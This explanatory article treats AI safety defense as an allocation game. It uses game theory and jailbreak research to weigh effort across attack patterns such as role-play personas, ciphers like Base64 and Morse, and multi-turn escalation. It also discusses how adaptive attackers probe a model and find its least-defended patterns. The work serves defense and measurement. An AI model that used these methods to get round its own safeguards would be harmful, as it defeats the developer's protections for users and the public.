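# Allocating limited defensive effort across known attack patterns when attackers adapt

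## Why the attacker's freedom to choose changes where effort should go

An AI developer knows many ways in which people get a model to produce harmful output, but has too little time, computing power and staff to block them all. The developer must decide how much work each one deserves, while attackers adapt. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language. Armies, coast guards and makers of spam filters faced forms of this problem before such models existed, and much of the theory comes from them.

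In safety fine-tuning, or safety post-training, developers train a language model further on examples until it refuses harmful requests, such as for help with a weapon, but still helps with harmless ones, such as a chemistry lesson. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, lists this training alongside monitoring for misuse and limits on who may use a model. It adds that the training has to withstand jailbreaks. A jailbreak is an input a user gives a model to make it do what its developer trained it not to do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes this from a prompt injection, in which an outsider tries to turn the system against its user.

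There are countless individual jailbreaks, but many share a method. An attack pattern is a recognizable method that works for many different harmful requests. In role-play, for example, the user asks the model to play a character who has no rules, then makes the real request to that character. In encoded text, the user writes the request in a cipher, which a capable model can decode but which looks little like the plain-language requests it learned to refuse. In multi-turn escalation, the user starts with an innocent question and moves toward the real request in small steps over many messages.

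In a simple example, a developer faces only these three patterns. A pattern's attack success rate is the share of attempts with it that get the harmful output. In tests, it is 60% for role-play, 40% for encoded text and 20% for multi-turn escalation. A successful attack does the same harm whichever pattern it uses. The developer has 3 units of effort, which can stand for whatever is scarce, such as training examples, compute, staff time, or the false refusals that users will tolerate. Each unit applied to a pattern halves its success rate, so a pattern that starts at rate *p* and receives *x* units ends at *p* × (1/2)^*x*.

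| Attack pattern | No effort | 1 unit | 2 units | 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 60% | 30% | 15% | 7.5% |
| Encoded text | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Multi-turn escalation | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |

These numbers don't describe a real model, and the halving rule is simpler than real training, where work on one pattern can help or hurt defense against another. But they are enough to illustrate the choice of where to put the 3 units. An obvious approach is to use past failures to decide which allocation would reduce the total most. Whether that is good advice depends on what causes the failures.

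### Hazards that ignore the defense

Suppose the three rows of the table describe spelling errors. A model misreads 60% of requests with missing letters, 40% of those with swapped letters and 20% of those with a wrong word. In the log of faulty requests, 80% have missing letters and the other two kinds make up 10% each. The model fails on 54% of faulty requests (0.8 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.1 × 20). If the developer puts all 3 units on missing letters, the failure rate falls to 12%, the lowest any division of the units can achieve.

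That 12% will also last, because people who type in a hurry don't know which of their errors the model handles badly, and wouldn't choose their errors that way if they did. The log is therefore a fair sample of what they will type in the future, so its average is the right thing to reduce.

Now let the rows be attack patterns again, with the same log, in which 80% of past attempts used role-play and 10% used each of the others. The arithmetic doesn't change. All 3 units go to role-play, and the average success rate over past attempts drops from 54% to 12%. But attackers find that role-play has stopped working, try encoded text, and succeed 40% of the time. The 12% average is accurate for the attempts in the log but far too low for the next ones, because the repair changed which attempts people make. For an attacker who always uses the best pattern, the success rate fell from 60% to 40%, a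 drop of a third, while the average over the logged attempts fell by more than three quarters.

The shares in such a log are suspect too. Role-play may have made up 80% of the attempts because it worked best against the old defense. A pattern can be rare because it is weak or because attackers haven't needed it yet, and a count of attempts isn't enough to distinguish the two. Fixed test sets have a similar flaw. Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers commonly evaluate defenses on stored jailbreaks that worked against an earlier model when they were published. This practice made most of the 12 defenses that the team later broke look stronger than they were.

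Many people paste in an old prompt, fail and give up, and the average from the log is still a decent guide for them. If half of all attempts came from these people and half from attackers who switch to the best remaining pattern, the developer in the example should expect a success rate of 26%, midway between 12% and 40%. But the people who switch are likely to be the ones who want the harmful output most.

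Shah and colleagues make the same distinction when they sort the risks of advanced AI, separating mistakes, where nobody intends harm, from misuse, where "the user is an adversary". They expect standard engineering practices such as testing to address much of the risk from mistakes. For misuse, they want testers who attack the system deliberately (a red team), and they give those testers extra advantages because a real attacker may try much harder.

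### Terms from game theory

Game theory studies situations in which each party's result depends on what the others choose, and defensive allocation is one of them. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) explains to control engineers that nobody can judge a division of defensive resources in isolation, because its value depends on where the attacker strikes, and the attacker decides that with the expected defense in mind.

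An adaptive attacker learns about the defense, then picks or designs the attack that works best against it. The attacker in the example can only pick from three patterns, but a real one may also design a fourth. Nasr and colleagues describe this stronger kind of attacker, who reworks the method to counter a particular defense and spends considerable resources doing so.

A best response is the choice that gives a player the most, given what the other player does. The attacker's best response is role-play if the defender has put no effort into any defense, and encoded text if the defender has put all their effort into stopping role-play.

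In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. The example is zero-sum as long as the defender counts only harmful outputs, since each one gives the attacker a point and takes one from the defender. It stops being zero-sum once the defender also counts over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests, because this hurts the defender without helping the attacker. Many authors speak of constant-sum games, in which the two players' results add up to a fixed total; these differ from zero-sum games only in how the results are scored.

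An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone. If the defender puts 3 units on role-play and the attacker uses encoded text, the pair is not an equilibrium, because the defender would do better by moving the units to encoded text. The attacker would then go back to role-play and its 60%, the defender would want to move the units back, and the cycle would repeat.

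One way out of such circles is a mixed strategy, which is a choice made at random with set probabilities. Suppose a reviewer has time each day to read either the suspicious role-play conversations or the suspicious encoded ones. If the schedule is fixed, attackers can wait for a day when their kind of conversation goes unread. If the reviewer tosses a coin each morning, attackers can't tell which kind will be read that day, even if they know about the coin. Paarporn and Marden stress that this randomness matters in practice, because any adversary who can foresee a definite allocation can exploit it.

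### From battlefields to spam filters

The French mathematician Émile Borel described the first allocation game in 1921. Two commanders simultaneously divide their forces among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each field. According to Boix-Adserà, Edelman and Jayanti (2020), in *The Multiplayer Colonel Blotto Game*, Borel's paper was also the first in game theory to describe mixed strategies, in which players choose at random among their options. Randomizing helps because an opponent can exploit a predictable division. If each side has nine companies and there are three equal fields, a commander who always sends three companies to each loses to an opponent who abandons one field and sends four and five to the others. Sources differ on when Borel solved the three-field case. Boix-Adserà and colleagues give 1938, in work with Jean Ville, while Paarporn and Marden credit the 1921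 text. Borel also suspected that some games have no settled value even when the players randomize, as *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* recounts. John von Neumann proved in his minimax theorem of 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options does have such a value, an average payoff that the first player can guarantee and the second can prevent the first from exceeding. Gross and Wagner (1950) later named the commander Colonel Blotto in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation.

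Machine learning researchers took up the subject through spam filtering. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) observed that nearly all methods for learning from data assumed that the process producing the data did not react to the learner. Some methods allowed for drift, where the data change over time, but not for changes made in response to the filter. Spammers were making such changes, adding words common in legitimate mail as soon as filters learned the words typical of spam. The paper therefore modeled spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, each with gains and costs.

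The ordinary filter in their game, a naive Bayes filter, adds up the evidence from each word in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of word changes that brings the total below the threshold, and makes those changes if they cost less than the delivered message is worth. To account for this, the team's new filter computes which spam messages a spammer would have turned into each innocent-looking message, and counts the probabilities of those originals as evidence for blocking it.

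One experiment compared an ordinary spam filter with a new one on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. With the mildest of three penalties for blocking legitimate mail, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when they arrived unaltered. It missed all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message. The new filter missed 93 of these altered messages and blocked no legitimate mail. It did less well when the spammer swapped words for synonyms, missing 164 messages to the ordinary filter's 408. The ordinary filter's failure against added words illustrates the allocation problem, since a defense that stops most past attacks can fail completely once attackers adapt to it.

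It is less clear how far this result applies to other settings. The filter did so well partly because its designers knew the spammer's costs and methods exactly, and because the spammer assumed it was an ordinary filter. Dalvi and colleagues did not try to compute a full equilibrium, which they judged intractable in general and unhelpful against an opponent who plays badly. Their game was also not zero-sum. When a spam message got through, the spammer gained 20 points and the filter lost 1, and the spammer lost a point for every added word without the filter gaining one.

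When the two sides took turns for many rounds in the word-adding version, play never settled. The spammer added the words that looked most innocent, the filter learned to associate them with spam, and the spammer dropped them. Once they stopped appearing in spam, the words came to look innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them. The filter's performance swung between two levels for as long as the experiment ran.

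Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, objected to the other half of the assumption, that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter, because real attackers don't. But they also showed how an attacker can efficiently learn enough about simple filters to get past them, and demonstrated this on spam data. A chatbot user is in much the same position, since he can send any message and read the reply. In the three-pattern example, an attacker could find out that encoded text works best without knowing that all 3 units went to role-play. Twenty attempts with each pattern would produce roughly eight successes with encoded text, four with multi-turn escalation and one or two with role-play.

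## Listing the attack patterns and measuring each

A developer can assign effort only to attack patterns it has named, so the first step is to sort jailbreaks into a finite list of patterns. Three published lists were compiled in quite different ways.

### Three published lists

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a list of attack tactics drawn from real chatbot conversations. The researchers took single-message conversations from two public collections of chatbot logs, selected those a moderation tool had flagged, and kept the prompts that got a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model, about 16,850 in all. They read some 200 of these and wrote down 35 tactics, such as asking the model to play an evil bot or telling it not to apologize. Then they had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, search every prompt for these tactics and for new ones. It found 105,438 examples, about six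 per prompt, and the researchers grouped these into 5,688 clusters with similar definitions.

In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model against a defending one. They built a grid to steer the attacker toward trying every kind of attack instead of repeating its few best. The grid crosses 12 kinds of harm, from election misinformation to chemical weapons, with ten styles of attack, including slang, role-play and emotional manipulation, which makes 120 cells. Every attack goes into exactly one cell, which the attacker has to name. The harms are the categories of Llama Guard 4, a model that classifies unsafe text, except for sexual content, which the team dropped because the automatic grader flagged too many harmless prompts there, and abuse of code tools, which they dropped because the defending model couldn't run code. The styles come unchanged from an earlier project,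 Rainbow Teaming.

*How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten categories of attack for A-MESS, its method of choosing which attacks to train on. Each category is a source of training data that a defender can include or leave out. Some are narrow, such as putting the request in the past tense. A broader one, optimized suffixes, covers three published methods that use a computer search to find strings to add to the request.

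| List | Entries | Role-play | Encoded text | Multi-turn escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WildTeaming at Scale*, list made by hand | 35 tactics | Four entries: evil bot, sexual character, assigned personality, good bot against bad bot | One entry, for pseudonyms and coded language | None |
| Yu and colleagues | 12 harms × 10 styles | One style, so 12 cells | None; misspellings and word play come closest | None |
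| Zhou and colleagues | 10 categories | One entry | One entry, for Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits | None |

The last column is the most worrying, because a developer who adopted any of these lists unchanged would put no effort into defending against the third pattern in the running example. The list made from chat logs has this gap because it uses only single-message conversations.

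Collecting attacks from an automated attacker can produce an even narrower list. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained an attacking model against a fixed defender. The attacker's attempts were varied at first but later converged on a few kinds, such as requests for disinformation campaigns.

There is also no natural number of patterns. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) uses 50 features to summarize 1,000 jailbreaks built from the tactics in those 5,688 clusters. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), the same clustering method sorted successful harmful requests into 14 topics in one setting and 24 in another, mainly because the second had more successful attacks to sort.

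### Splitting and merging patterns

Under some allocation rules, the way a developer divides the list changes how much effort each attack pattern receives. Suppose the developer in the running example gives every pattern an equal share. Each of the three gets 1 unit, and success rates fall to 30% for role-play, 20% for encoded text and 10% for multi-turn escalation. Then a colleague replaces the entry for encoded text with separate entries for Base64, the Caesar cipher, ASCII codes and Morse code, so each of the six entries now gets half a unit. If training on any one code works against all four, encoded text receives 2 units in total and its success rate drops to 10%. Role-play, with half a unit, drops only to 42%. The success rate of the attacker's best option has risen from 30% to 42%, although neither the model nor the attacks have changed.

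Giving each cell of the DACE grid an equal share of effort would have a similar effect on harms, since election misinformation would get as much as chemical weapons.

A worst-case rule, which makes the attacker's best option as poor as possible, is less sensitive to splitting one pattern into several, because four codes with the same success rate have the same maximum as one. The developer wastes effort only if he wrongly believes that each code needs its own training, and so spends four times the effort on the same protection.

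Merging attack patterns is more dangerous under this rule. The 40% success rate for encoded text might be an average of 10% for Base64 and 70% for Morse code. An attacker would use Morse code, so encoded text would be a bigger threat than role-play, which has a 60% success rate, but the average ranks encoded text second. The rule should use the success rate of the most successful attack in each group.

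Two attacks can therefore share an entry if they succeed about equally often and training against one also protects against the other. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how far this protection carries over. They showed each defense one example of each of six attack strategies, including ciphers and multi-turn escalation. The best defense was a classifier, a separate model that reads each request and blocks suspicious ones. After training, it cut the success rate by an average of 99.6% for new attacks of the same variety and 93.6% for unseen variants, such as Morse code after training on the Caesar cipher and ASCII codes. Protection mostly carried over, which supports a single entry for ciphers with this defense. But the unseen variants kept 6.4% of their original success, sixteen times the 0.4% that familiar attacks kept, and an adaptive attacker would find this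 difference.

Real prompts also mix patterns. A prompt that combines six tactics counts toward six entries in *WildTeaming at Scale*, while Yu and colleagues would put it in a single cell. Results are easier to interpret if the developer tests each pattern alone and adds separate entries for combinations that attackers often use. Adding every pair isn't practical, since 35 tactics make 595 pairs.

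### What to estimate for each pattern

The developer needs four estimates for each attack pattern: how often it succeeds now, how much harm a success does, what resources the attacker needs, and how fast its success rate falls as defensive effort rises.

A success rate is hard to interpret until the developer decides how many tries count as one attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reexamined a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who had reported success rates of 89% for their own jailbreak and 31% for a rival. The 89% came from the best of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% from a single response. With 392 tries, even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, each plain harmful request 50 times, with the randomness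 of its answers turned up. At least one try worked for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in a large earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, though with a different grader.

Retries can change which patterns look dangerous. In the running example, role-play succeeds on 60% of attempts, encoded text on 40% and multi-turn escalation on 20%. If every try were independent, an attacker with ten tries would succeed almost always with role-play, 99% of the time with encoded text and 89% with multi-turn escalation, so the threefold gap would nearly vanish. But a rate of 20% can also mean that one request in five always works and the others never do, in which case retrying leaves the rate at 20%. To distinguish these cases, the developer has to test many different requests several times each and keep the results for each request.

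The requests must also be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one published test set included a question about tips for adult dating apps, and that only one of its ten requests about political activities clearly broke the provider's rules. They add that automatic graders can make more mistakes on some attack methods than on others.

The developer also can't copy success rates from someone else's model. Zhou and colleagues tested attacks on Llama 3 8B with no added defense and measured success rates of 62% for optimized suffixes, 27% for telling the model not to refuse, and 0% for role-play. But role-play was among the most common themes in the chat logs behind *WildTeaming at Scale*, where every prompt had worked against another model.

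None of the three lists includes weights for harm, so the developer has to set them by judgment, and they can reverse a ranking. If multi-turn escalation produced answers four times as harmful as those from the other patterns, its 20% would count as 80%, more than role-play's 60%.

The effort and skill an attack requires are the hardest to estimate, and there is little evidence on them. *WildTeaming at Scale* reports that one method of computing suffixes would have needed about 15 hours on a high-end graphics processor to produce 30 candidates for a single request. Prompts composed from users' tactics needed on average 2.8 tries to succeed against Vicuna 7B, a small open model, and 8.6 against GPT-4. These figures measure the effort of creating an attack, but many attackers copy existing ones. In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), 95.3% of the expert participants imitated existing jailbreak prompts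 to some degree. For a pattern that is already public, the developer should record the effort of copying it, which may be close to zero.

### How fast success falls with effort

The running example assumes the halving rule, but a real developer can measure the curve. The developer trains several copies of the model, varying only the effort spent on one pattern, and tests each copy on attacks that weren't in its training data.

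Suppose role-play attacks succeed 60% of the time with no defensive effort, 33% with 1 unit and 14% with 2 units. The simplest curve assumes that each unit leaves the same fraction *r* of the success rate, so the rate after *x* units is 60% × *r*^*x*. The rates at 0 and 2 units give *r* = √(14/60), or 0.48. The curve then predicts 29% after 1 unit, against the measured 33%. If each rate comes from 100 attempts, chance typically moves a rate near 30% by 4 or 5 points, so the measured rate is consistent with the curve. The estimate of *r* is still imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.37 to 0.62, so each unit may remove anywhere from 38% to 63% of the remaining successes.

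Two runs are enough to calculate *r*, but testing the shape of the curve takes a third. Peng and colleagues trained a classifier on a language model's imitations of one observed jailbreak per strategy. As the number of imitations per strategy rose from 0 to 1,000, the average attack success rate fell from 12% to about 1.3%. If each added example cuts the rate by the same proportion, the rate halves about every 310 examples and would reach 0.14% at 2,000. But a curve that falls faster and then levels off at 1.2% also fits both points, and in that case the second thousand examples would barely lower the rate. At 500 examples, the first curve predicts 3.9% and the second 2.2%. A run at that level would help decide between them, though it would need several hundred attempts to distinguish such low rates.

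The benefit of more imitations depends on the defense as well as the attack. More imitations roughly halved the attack success rate against two other defenses that Peng and colleagues tried, a set of text-matching rules and a simpler classifier. They barely helped a fourth defense, which adds a protective instruction to the user's prompt.

When the team had fewer imitations in these runs, they repeated them until the training set was as large as before, so "effort" here means variety of examples, not computing time. They also adjusted the classifier to keep its refusal rate at the original level, because a defense can otherwise appear to improve just by refusing more of everything. The figures are averages over six strategies whose numbers of examples rose together, so they don't give the slope for any one strategy.

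*WildTeaming at Scale* also reports only a combined curve. Adding 2,000 safety examples markedly improved the model's behavior, but raising its average score for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones above 95% took up to 60,000. The early examples improved behavior much more per example than the later ones.

Measuring a separate curve for each pattern takes many training runs. If all patterns share one run at zero effort and each needs two more, 3 patterns take 7 runs, 10 take 21, and the 120 cells of the DACE grid take 241. A developer with a long list will have to measure a few patterns and assume that similar ones have the same slope.

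### How chance distorts the ranking

Suppose that ten patterns all have a true success rate of 10% and that the developer tries each one 50 times. Each pattern should succeed five times on average, but the counts will vary by chance. The probability that a given pattern has seven successes or fewer is 0.878, so the probability that all ten do is 0.878^10, or 0.27. In the other 73% of such tests, at least one pattern shows a success rate of 16% or more. Over many repetitions, the highest of the ten observed rates averages about 17% and the lowest about 4%, a roughly fourfold difference due entirely to chance.

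Under a worst-case rule, the developer would put the next unit of effort into the pattern measured at 17%. When the developer tests that pattern again with 50 new attempts, the result will average 10% even if the training did nothing. The effort will appear to have removed two fifths of the successes, and the developer may also build that false slope into the effort curve. The overestimate grows with the length of the list. With 120 cells, each with a true rate of 10% and tested 50 times, the highest observed rate averages 22%.

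Making 200 attempts per pattern instead of 50 roughly halves the error, since the highest of the ten measured rates then averages about 13%. Testing in two stages takes 1,100 attempts instead of 2,000. The developer tries all ten patterns 50 times each, then gives the top three 200 new attempts each and uses only the new results for those three. The new results are free of the bias because they weren't used to choose the three patterns. A dangerous pattern can still miss the top three by chance, so retesting more patterns is safer when attempts take little effort.

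A small test leaves a pattern's true success rate uncertain. If 8 of 50 attempts succeed, a standard 95% interval runs from 8% to 29%. If the developer wants 95% confidence that all ten intervals contain their true rates, this one widens to between 6% and 35%. Both ranges include 10%. A pattern that never succeeds in 50 attempts may still have a true success rate of nearly 6%.

Pooling uses results from the whole list to correct each pattern's rate. With 50 attempts at a true rate of 10%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points (a variance of 18). If the observed rates vary no more than that, the best estimate for every pattern is the overall average. If their standard deviation is 6 points (a variance of 36), about half of the variance comes from real differences between patterns. Each rate should move halfway to the average, so with an average of 10%, an observed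 16% becomes 13%.

The same correction is equivalent to adding 5 imaginary successes and 45 imaginary failures to each pattern's results. Yu and colleagues also add imaginary results, but to individual attacks, with one success and one failure for each. An attack that worked in its only trial then gets an estimate of 67%, and one that worked in all ten of its trials gets 92%, although both have a raw success rate of 100%. But this pulls every estimate toward 50%, which would be far too high for patterns that succeed about 10% of the time.

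Pooling also lowers the estimate for a pattern that really is unusually dangerous, which is a drawback for a defender who fears the worst case. The developer should therefore run more attempts on an outlier before dismissing it as luck. More attempts cannot correct a test that uses the wrong requests or counts the wrong answers as successes, the kind of error that mainly concerns Chouldechova and colleagues.

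## Deciding which game is being played

The best way to divide defensive effort depends on what attackers know about the defense, what resources they have and what they want, as well as on each attack pattern's success rate and effort curve. Game theorists have separate models for different assumptions about attackers, and a developer who picks the wrong model can solve it correctly and still put the effort in the wrong place.

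### Who moves first, and what the other side sees

In a simultaneous game, each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to a choice, and the other (the follower) sees it before responding.

Releasing a model resembles a leader's move. The developer finishes the safety training, and attackers can then send the model messages until they find its weaknesses. If the developer also publishes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, it can't take the move back because people can keep copies. Human review is harder to observe. Outsiders don't know which conversations a reviewer reads today, so a simultaneous game may describe it better.

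The difference can matter a great deal. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) gives a small example. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader does better with a than with b whatever the follower does. The follower can work this out and plays c, so the leader gets 1. If the leader instead publicly commits to tossing a coin between a and b, the follower expects 0.5 from either c or d. If the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favor by playing d, the leader averages 2.5. Making b slightly more likely than a would make d strictly better for the follower.

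Under that rule for ties, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy never does worse than in an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because the leader can always commit to the equilibrium strategy. But a defender who isn't sure whether attackers are watching still has to choose between the two solutions.

In a zero-sum game with finitely many options, the choice of model doesn't matter because both give the same strategies. The same is true of the three-pattern example if the developer can split effort finely, since effort on each pattern has diminishing returns.

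Korzhyk and colleagues extended this agreement to many security games that are not zero-sum. In a security game, the defender covers some of many targets and the attacker strikes one. Covering the target that is struck always helps the defender and hurts the attacker, but not necessarily by the same amount. When both sides move simultaneously, the defender's equilibrium strategies are exactly the minimax ones, which make the attacker's best option as poor as possible. They prove this by constructing a zero-sum game in which the attacker's payoffs are unchanged and the defender's are the negatives of the attacker's, then showing that the defender has the same equilibrium strategies in both games.

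The best strategy to commit to is also one of these minimax strategies if every resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. Police dogs at Los Angeles airport meet this condition because each dog covers a single terminal. Air marshals don't, because a marshal who flies out also has to fly back, and so covers both flights or neither.

In an example where the condition fails, a single guard can protect either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker never wants to strike 3 or 4. The defender much prefers an attack on 1 to an attack on 2, but guarding the first pair all the time makes the attacker prefer 2. A defender who commits therefore guards the first pair only half the time, the attacker strikes 1, and the defender gets 9.5. In the simultaneous game, the defender has no reason to guard 3 and 4 because nobody attacks them, so the guard stays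 with the first pair, the attacker strikes 2, and the defender gets −2.

Safety training can come in bundles too. If examples against role-play also change how the model handles encoded text, the developer can't get one effect without the other. Even with bundles, it may rarely matter whether the defender commits first or both sides move simultaneously. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. In fewer than 6% of games with one attack and bundles of two or three targets, the best strategy to commit to was not an equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game. The share fell to zero as the number of available bundles grew. This result may not carry over to safety training, because the games had random payoffs and a developer's bundles are not random.

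The two models disagree much more often when the attacker can strike several targets at once. Suppose the attacker can strike two of three targets and the defender has one guard. The defender loses 11 from an attack on target 1, or 10 if it is guarded, and loses 3 from an attack on target 2 or 3, or nothing if it is guarded. A defender who commits to a schedule the attacker can see posts the guard at target 1 two thirds of the time, which is just enough to steer both attacks to the other targets, and loses 5 on average. If the attacker can't see the schedule, guarding target 1 has no deterrent effect and reduces the loss there by only 1. The defender therefore posts the guard only at target 2 or 3, the attacker strikes target 1 every time, and the average loss is 12.5.

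The multiple-attack case is probably the normal one for developers, since many people attack the same model at once. This matters less if the game is zero-sum, because the two game models then agree for any number of attacks.

Korzhyk and colleagues also sketched a game in which the attacker observes the defender's strategy only with some probability. If the best strategy to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy of the simultaneous game, it remains an equilibrium strategy in this game whatever the probability. When that condition holds, a developer doesn't need to estimate how many attackers probe the model before attacking.

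In all these games, an observant attacker knows the odds but not the outcome of the draw. This fits a reviewer who tosses a coin every morning to choose which pattern to check, but not a developer who tosses a coin once, trains the model against the chosen pattern and releases it, because attackers can then discover the outcome by testing the model.

### Whether attackers divide a budget too

In the three-pattern example, only the defender has a budget. The attacker picks a pattern, and the defender's effort alone determines how often the attack succeeds. This assumption is reasonable when attackers copy published prompts, which takes almost no effort. It is less reasonable when a team with limited time and computing power has to develop its own attacks, because work on one pattern leaves less of both for the others.

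Colonel Blotto games, in which whichever side commits more force to a battlefield wins it, describe this second case. *The Asymmetric Colonel Blotto Game* (Rubinstein-Salzedo and Zhu, 2017) defines each player's payoff as the share of battlefields won, with ties split equally.

The economist Brian Roberson solved the game in 2006 for any two budgets and three or more equal battlefields. Over a middle range of budgets, the weaker side's average share of the battlefields is its budget divided by twice the stronger side's. Within that range, a player with half the opponent's budget wins an average of 25% of the battlefields.

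An example with ten battlefields and budgets of 100 and 50 units shows where the 25% comes from. The stronger side sends each battlefield a random amount, with every value from 0 to 20 equally likely. If the weaker side sends 8 units to a battlefield, it wins there with probability 8/20. Each unit adds 1/20 to the chance of winning the battlefield it is sent to, so 50 units win an average of 2.5 battlefields out of ten, or 25%. Sending more than 20 to one battlefield would waste the excess.

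The weaker side can also guarantee itself an average of 2.5 battlefields. It abandons each battlefield with probability one half and otherwise draws an amount between 0 and 20 in the same way, so it uses an average of 5 units per battlefield, or 50 in total. Against this, the stronger side wins on average the half of the battlefields that are abandoned, and its 100 units win it another 2.5.

The difficult part of the mathematics is making the random amounts add up to exactly 100 or 50 every time. The weaker side's budget must also cover the largest amount it might draw, which is 2/*n* of the stronger side's budget when there are *n* battlefields. This is why the rule has a lower limit. *Errata* (Roberson, 2010) puts the middle range at budget ratios above 2/*n* and up to 1. Just below that range, the weaker side does worse than the rule predicts. With three battlefields and half the opponent's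 budget, it wins an average of 2/9 of them, or 22%. At a ratio of 1/*n* or less it wins nothing, because the stronger side can match the weaker side's entire budget on every battlefield.

In a General Lotto game, each player has to stay within budget only on average, which makes the game much easier to solve than one where the amounts must add up exactly. *Beyond Arbitrary Allocations* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) gives the weaker side's share of the total value as half the ratio of its budget to the stronger side's, for any number of battlefields and even if their values differ. A developer whose computing budget can run over in one month and under in the next is closer to this version.

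An equally strong opponent who knows a fixed division can abandon the most heavily defended battlefield and win the rest, as with the nine companies on three fields. A weaker opponent also gains from knowing it. If the stronger side in the example always sends 10 units to each of the ten battlefields, the weaker side can send 12.5 units to each of four and win all four, compared with an average of 2.5 against a random division. An uneven division doesn't help the stronger side, because the opponent would attack the four most lightly defended battlefields.

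In the three-pattern example, more effort lowers the success rate gradually, whereas in Blotto a tiny difference in effort decides the whole battlefield. If attacks on a language model worked like Blotto, releasing a model with a fixed allocation would be a serious mistake. But suppose the developer in the three-pattern example tosses a coin and puts all 3 units on role-play or all 3 on encoded text. An attacker who knows about the coin but not the result can use role-play and succeed 34% of the time on average. If the developer instead puts 1.5 units on each, the attacker's best rate is 21%, even if he knows the exact division. Randomizing helps when coverage is all or nothing, as when a reviewer either reads a conversation or doesn't.

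Standard Blotto games also assume that both sides can spread their budgets as thinly as they like. Paarporn and Marden studied a General Lotto game in which one player can enter only a single contest at a time, which they consider more realistic for many attacks. In their example, three contests are worth 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 of the total. A defender with half the attacker's budget keeps 62.5% of the value if the attacker is limited to one contest at a time, and 25% if the attacker can spread out. With equal budgets, the defender keeps 70% and 50% respectively.

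They also computed a strategy for an attacker with a tenth of the defender's budget. This attacker enters the least valuable contest 55% of the time and the most valuable only 18% of the time, because the defender guards the valuable one more heavily. A target can therefore appear rarely in the attack log because the defender guards it well.

### What counts as a win

The defender also has to work out how results on different patterns combine. An attacker may choose one pattern, so only its success rate matters. He may use all of them and gain from each success, so the total matters, as in Blotto. Or he may need only one success on any pattern, so the defense must hold against all of them.

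In the three-pattern example, the best division in whole units is the same under all three rules, with 2 units on role-play and 1 on encoded text, because every unit halves the rate it is applied to. Suppose instead that role-play resists training and each unit removes only a tenth of its successes, while the other two patterns respond as before. The table shows three divisions of the 3 units, listed in the order role-play, encoded text, multi-turn escalation. In the last two columns, the attacker tries each pattern once, and the attempts are independent.

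| Units | Highest success rate | Average number of successes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 44% | 1.04 | 73% |
| 0, 2, 1 | 60% | 0.80 | 68% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 54% | 0.84 | 67% |

Each division is the best for one of the rules, although 1, 2, 0 ties with the last row on the chance of at least one success. Against an attacker who picks one pattern, the developer has to work on role-play even though progress is slow. If the total number of successes matters, the developer should leave role-play alone and work where effort removes the most successes.

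The right rule depends on the harm. Each harassing message does its own damage, so the total matters. If the output is a working method for making a weapon, one success may be enough, because the person who obtains it can pass it on. When attackers can retry easily, the single-choice case also becomes a weakest-link case, since an attacker who fails with role-play can try encoded text a minute later.

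Weakest-link games are hard for defenders. If a model blocks each of 20 patterns 95% of the time, and the attempts are independent, it blocks an attacker who tries every pattern once only 36% of the time. Raising that to 90% requires cutting every pattern's success rate from 5% to about 0.5%. The attacker's chance of at least one success is lower if the same requests tend to get through each time, as with repeated tries of one pattern.

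Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analyzed a game in which the defender must hold every front and the attacker needs to win only one. When there are many fronts, the defender's payoff is zero, even if it has an advantage on each. In equilibrium, the defender sometimes makes no effort at all. Their defender chooses how much effort to spend, whereas a developer with a fixed budget gains nothing by leaving it unused. But a developer facing many attack patterns might do better to spend that budget on, for example, limiting who can use the model than on blocking patterns one at a time.

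The attacker in a weakest-link game also has less reason to spread out. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2010) tested this in a laboratory experiment. When the side that spent more on a target was sure to win it, attackers put everything into one random target more than 80% of the time, as theory predicts. When spending more only improved the odds, theory predicts that attackers will spread their forces equally, but they still concentrated on one random target almost 45% of the time. In this second case, a defender who relies on the theory may prepare for the wrong attack.

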